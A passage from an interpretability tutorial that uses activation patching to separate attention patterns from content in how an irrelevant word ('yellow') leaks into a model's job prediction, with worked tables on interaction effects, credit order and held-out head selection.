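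Measuring only the first token would be misleading, because "school" also begins "school teacher" and "school counsellor". The lift would be only 0.7, and an edit that changed the answer to "school teacher" could leave it unchanged, so the leak would seem to have survived. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) describes the same problem with universities. When asked where 91 people had studied, a model began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, which is weak evidence that it knew the right one. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in rare cases, the most likely first token did not belong to the most likely whole answer.

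*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) says that almost all research on model internals has used single-token answers. Scoring a fixed phrase is not much harder. As *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains, one appends the phrase to the prompt, runs the model once and adds up the log-probabilities of the phrase's tokens. The three predictions come from the positions of "a", "school" and "bus", so any edit to what the model reads from the prompt has to cover all three positions.

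Logarithms are better than plain probabilities here because the same increase in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes. The choice of measure can also change which parts of a model seem important. In GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found larger effects at the last token of a fact's subject when measured with probabilities than with logit differences.

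$S$ is ambiguous because it rises when the phrase gains probability and also when the other jobs lose it, so a study should report both changes. In this example, the increase comes entirely from the phrase's gain.

### Attention patterns and content

The two prompts differ in one word, and only attention heads can carry its influence to later positions. The lift must therefore come from where the heads look, from the content they read, or from both. To separate these, one records every attention pattern in both runs, then runs each prompt again with the patterns from the other:

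| | Content from the "purple" run | Content from the "yellow" run |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the "purple" run | 0 | 1.4 |
| Patterns from the "yellow" run | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The yellow patterns alone give a lift of 0.2, and the yellow content alone gives 1.4. Together they give 2.0, which is more than the sum. The difference is the interaction:

$$2.0 - 1.4 - 0.2 + 0 = 0.4$$

A single head is enough to produce all four numbers. Suppose it gives "purple" a weight of 0.35 and "yellow" a weight of 0.45. Per unit of weight, the content of "purple" adds 2 to $S$ and the content of "yellow" adds 6:

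| Patterns | Content | Weight × content | Lift over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Purple | 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 | 0 |
| Yellow | Purple | 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Purple | Yellow | 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Yellow | Yellow | 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 | 2.0 |

The interaction is the extra weight times the extra content, 0.10 × 4 = 0.4. It exists only when both are present, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

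The size of each effect therefore depends on how it is measured. Inserting the yellow content into the control run adds 1.4, but removing it from the "yellow" run subtracts 1.8, because the interaction disappears too. For the patterns, the two figures are 0.2 and 0.6. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effects of inserting and removing a component's output always differ by exactly this interaction. They can differ greatly. In a task where GPT-2 Small had to choose the right name, inserting one head's output into the control run raised the right name's lead by 2.58, while removing it from the normal run lowered the lead by only 0.29.

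They also show that interactions tend to be small when the two prompts produce similar internal vectors. On a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, inserting and removing gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads (correlation 0.996). With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in one of the larger models. This is another reason to prefer "He likes purple" to a control with no first sentence.

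In the example, the content the heads carry accounts for 70–90% of the lift and their attention patterns account for 10–30%, depending on whether the interaction between the two is counted with the content or the patterns.

However, the experiment can detect only what differs between the two colours. The head gives even "purple" a weight of 0.35, which may be far too much for a detail irrelevant to the man's job. Because both colours receive at least this weight, it adds nothing to the pattern effect, but without it the yellow content would have much less influence. A remedy could therefore still target attention.

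Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*. They gave models a procedure to follow, such as vegan cooking, and a retrieved text that partly violated it, such as a tiramisu recipe with eggs. Then they replaced the attention weights, the content (value vectors) or both with those from a run in which the text fitted the procedure. In Llama 3 8B, replacing both shifted the model's preference towards valid answers by 1.37. Replacing only the content shifted it by 0.93 and replacing only the weights by 0.21, so the interaction between them accounts for the other 0.23. In all four models tested, the content alone recovered 65–83% of the full effect and the weights alone 9–15%. The retrieved text was relevant to the task, though, so leakage prompts may behave differently.

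Other tasks give more extreme results, in both directions. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) examines how Llama 2 7B reassembles a word from pieces such as "po" and "or". Almost all of the effect of the model's attention heads came through the content, and replacing the attention patterns changed very little.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in a model that also processes images. They showed it a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a certain shape. They then replaced the queries and keys of a few heads, which determine the attention patterns, with those from a run with a different request and layout. In 95% of cases, the model read its letter from the panel that had been correct in the other run. When they replaced only the image content that such heads read, the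 answer stayed the same, also in 95% of cases.

### Following the content

The next step is to find out where the 1.4 from the yellow content comes from. One keeps the purple patterns in place and makes four edits, in the order in which the model computes:

1. Replace the input vector of "yellow" with that of "purple", but hold the MLP outputs at that position at their yellow values. The lift falls from 1.4 to 1.1. If the MLP layers could respond to the change, this edit would simply recreate the control and remove the whole 1.4.
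2. Restore the input vector and replace the MLP outputs at that position instead. The lift falls to 0.3.
3. Undo that edit and replace the writes of 12 selected heads. The lift falls to 0.5.
4. Undo that too, and remove from the output vectors of "school", "bus" and "driver" whatever they share with the output vector of "yellow". Measured again with both prompts, the lift is 1.1.

The four reductions add up to 2.6, although there was only 1.4 to explain. Keeping each edit in place while adding the next makes the total correct, but the credit then depends on the order:

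| Edit | Removed on its own | Removed in the order above | Removed in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input vector of "yellow" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| MLP outputs at "yellow" | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Writes of the 12 heads | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Overlap of output vectors | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the order above, the heads seem to contribute nothing, because the first two edits have already removed everything they would have carried. In reverse order, the heads get half the credit and the input vector gets none.

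The parts don't add up because the causes act in series. The MLP layers add content at "yellow", and heads then have to carry it, so an edit at either stage interrupts the same influence. A table of sources and routes makes this clearer:

| Source of the content | Carried by the 12 heads | Carried by other heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input vector | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| MLP outputs | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
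| Total | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The two sources add up to 1.4, as do the two routes, but adding a source to a route counts some of the influence twice. Here, the content of the input vector favours the phrase only through overlapping output vectors, so the first and last edits remove the same 0.3.

An experimenter can measure the double counting by replacing the MLP outputs and the 12 heads' writes together. This removes 1.3, while their separate effects add up to 2.0. The difference of 0.7 comes from the MLP content that those heads carry. In a real model, nonlinear layers would make these sums less exact.

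*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) shows one cause acting through another in a real model. The researchers corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the internal vector at the subject's last token. This brought back the right answer, even when they restored the vector in an early layer. The early-layer effect vanished when they froze the MLP outputs in their corrupted state, so those vectors had been acting through the MLP layers.

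Parts that can replace one another cause the opposite error, because removing only one of them has little effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing eleven heads from GPT-2 Small one at a time lowered the right name's lead by a total of 0.67, while removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30. A random set of the same size showed no such difference.

Replacing more heads can have a smaller effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads known to handle the name task, which lowered the right name's lead by about 4.8. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads helped when the 26 were working normally but favoured the wrong name when those 26 were replaced. A study of leakage should therefore report the combined effect of the selected heads as well as their individual scores.

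### Repeating the test with other words

A result from one prompt might not hold for others. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that when a head is removed, the amount a model compensates varies greatly between prompts, and the model sometimes overcorrects.

One could therefore repeat the experiment with 60 concept words, each paired with a control word of the same kind and token length. Each concept word also needs a target phrase, such as "eucalyptus leaves" for "koalas". It is best to choose these phrases before testing, from people's associations or another model's answers, because choosing the phrases the tested model leaks most would exaggerate the average lift.

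Researchers would select the heads using 30 of the words and test them on the other 30. Gandikota and colleagues used 200 pairs of runs to rank 1,152 heads, another 100 to decide how many to keep, and 500 new pairs to test the selected heads. Their 16 selected heads redirected the model in 85.9% of the test pairs, while random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%.

Random heads are a fair control only if their outputs are about as large as those of the selected heads. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), turning off 24 selected heads in Mistral 7B shifted the difference between two answers' logits by 0.45. Turning off 24 random heads shifted it by only 0.01, but the shift was 0.31 when the random heads had output matrices of the same size as the selected heads' matrices. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026)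 uses stricter controls, comparing each real edit with 32 random edits of exactly the same size and four edits that should change nothing.

Suppose that the yellow content's 1.4 is also the average content effect for the other words. On the 30 words used for selection, replacing the 12 heads' writes removes 0.8 of it. On the new words, the results are:

| Edit | Average lift removed |
|---|---|
| Selected heads, with writes from the control run | 0.6 |
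| Random heads from the same layers with equally large writes, also from the control run | 0.1 |
| Selected heads, with writes from a rephrased prompt ("He loves yellow") | 0.1 |
| Selected heads, with their own writes put back | 0 |

The fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is expected if some heads were selected partly by luck. The selected heads still remove 0.5 more than the random ones. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the 30 words, its standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.09, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Prompts about the same word are not independent, so each word should count only once.

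The heads probably carry information about the colour, not just the wording, because the lift remains when the writes come from another sentence about yellow.

### Three possible results

Suppose that the average lift on the new words is again 2.0. The experiment could still come out in quite different ways:

| Patterns only | Content only | Both | Interaction | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | Mainly content |
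| 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 | Mainly attention |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | Mixed |

If the content dominates, the diagnosis depends on the later edits. In the worked example, replacing the MLP outputs at "yellow" removed 1.1 of the 1.4, while editing the overlap removed only 0.3. These results support a stored association. Copying combined with vector overlap would be the better explanation if the two figures were reversed and the selected heads raised "yellow" itself more than the phrase.

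If the attention patterns dominate, the concept word changes which positions the heads attend to, and this favours the target phrase even when the heads read the control word's content. The two halves of $S$ then help explain why. If the phrase gains probability, the heads may be reading more from a position whose content favours it. If the other jobs lose probability instead, the heads may be reading less from "works as a", which supports common jobs. The next step would be to split the attention scores into features.

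In the mixed case, the concept word adds content that favours the leaked answer and also draws the heads' attention to that content. Neither has much effect alone. Removing the concept word's attention patterns lowers the lift from 2.0 to 0.4, and removing its content lowers it to 0.2. The remaining 1.4 comes from their interaction and has no correct division between them, so the diagnosis should name both causes, and a remedy could target either one.
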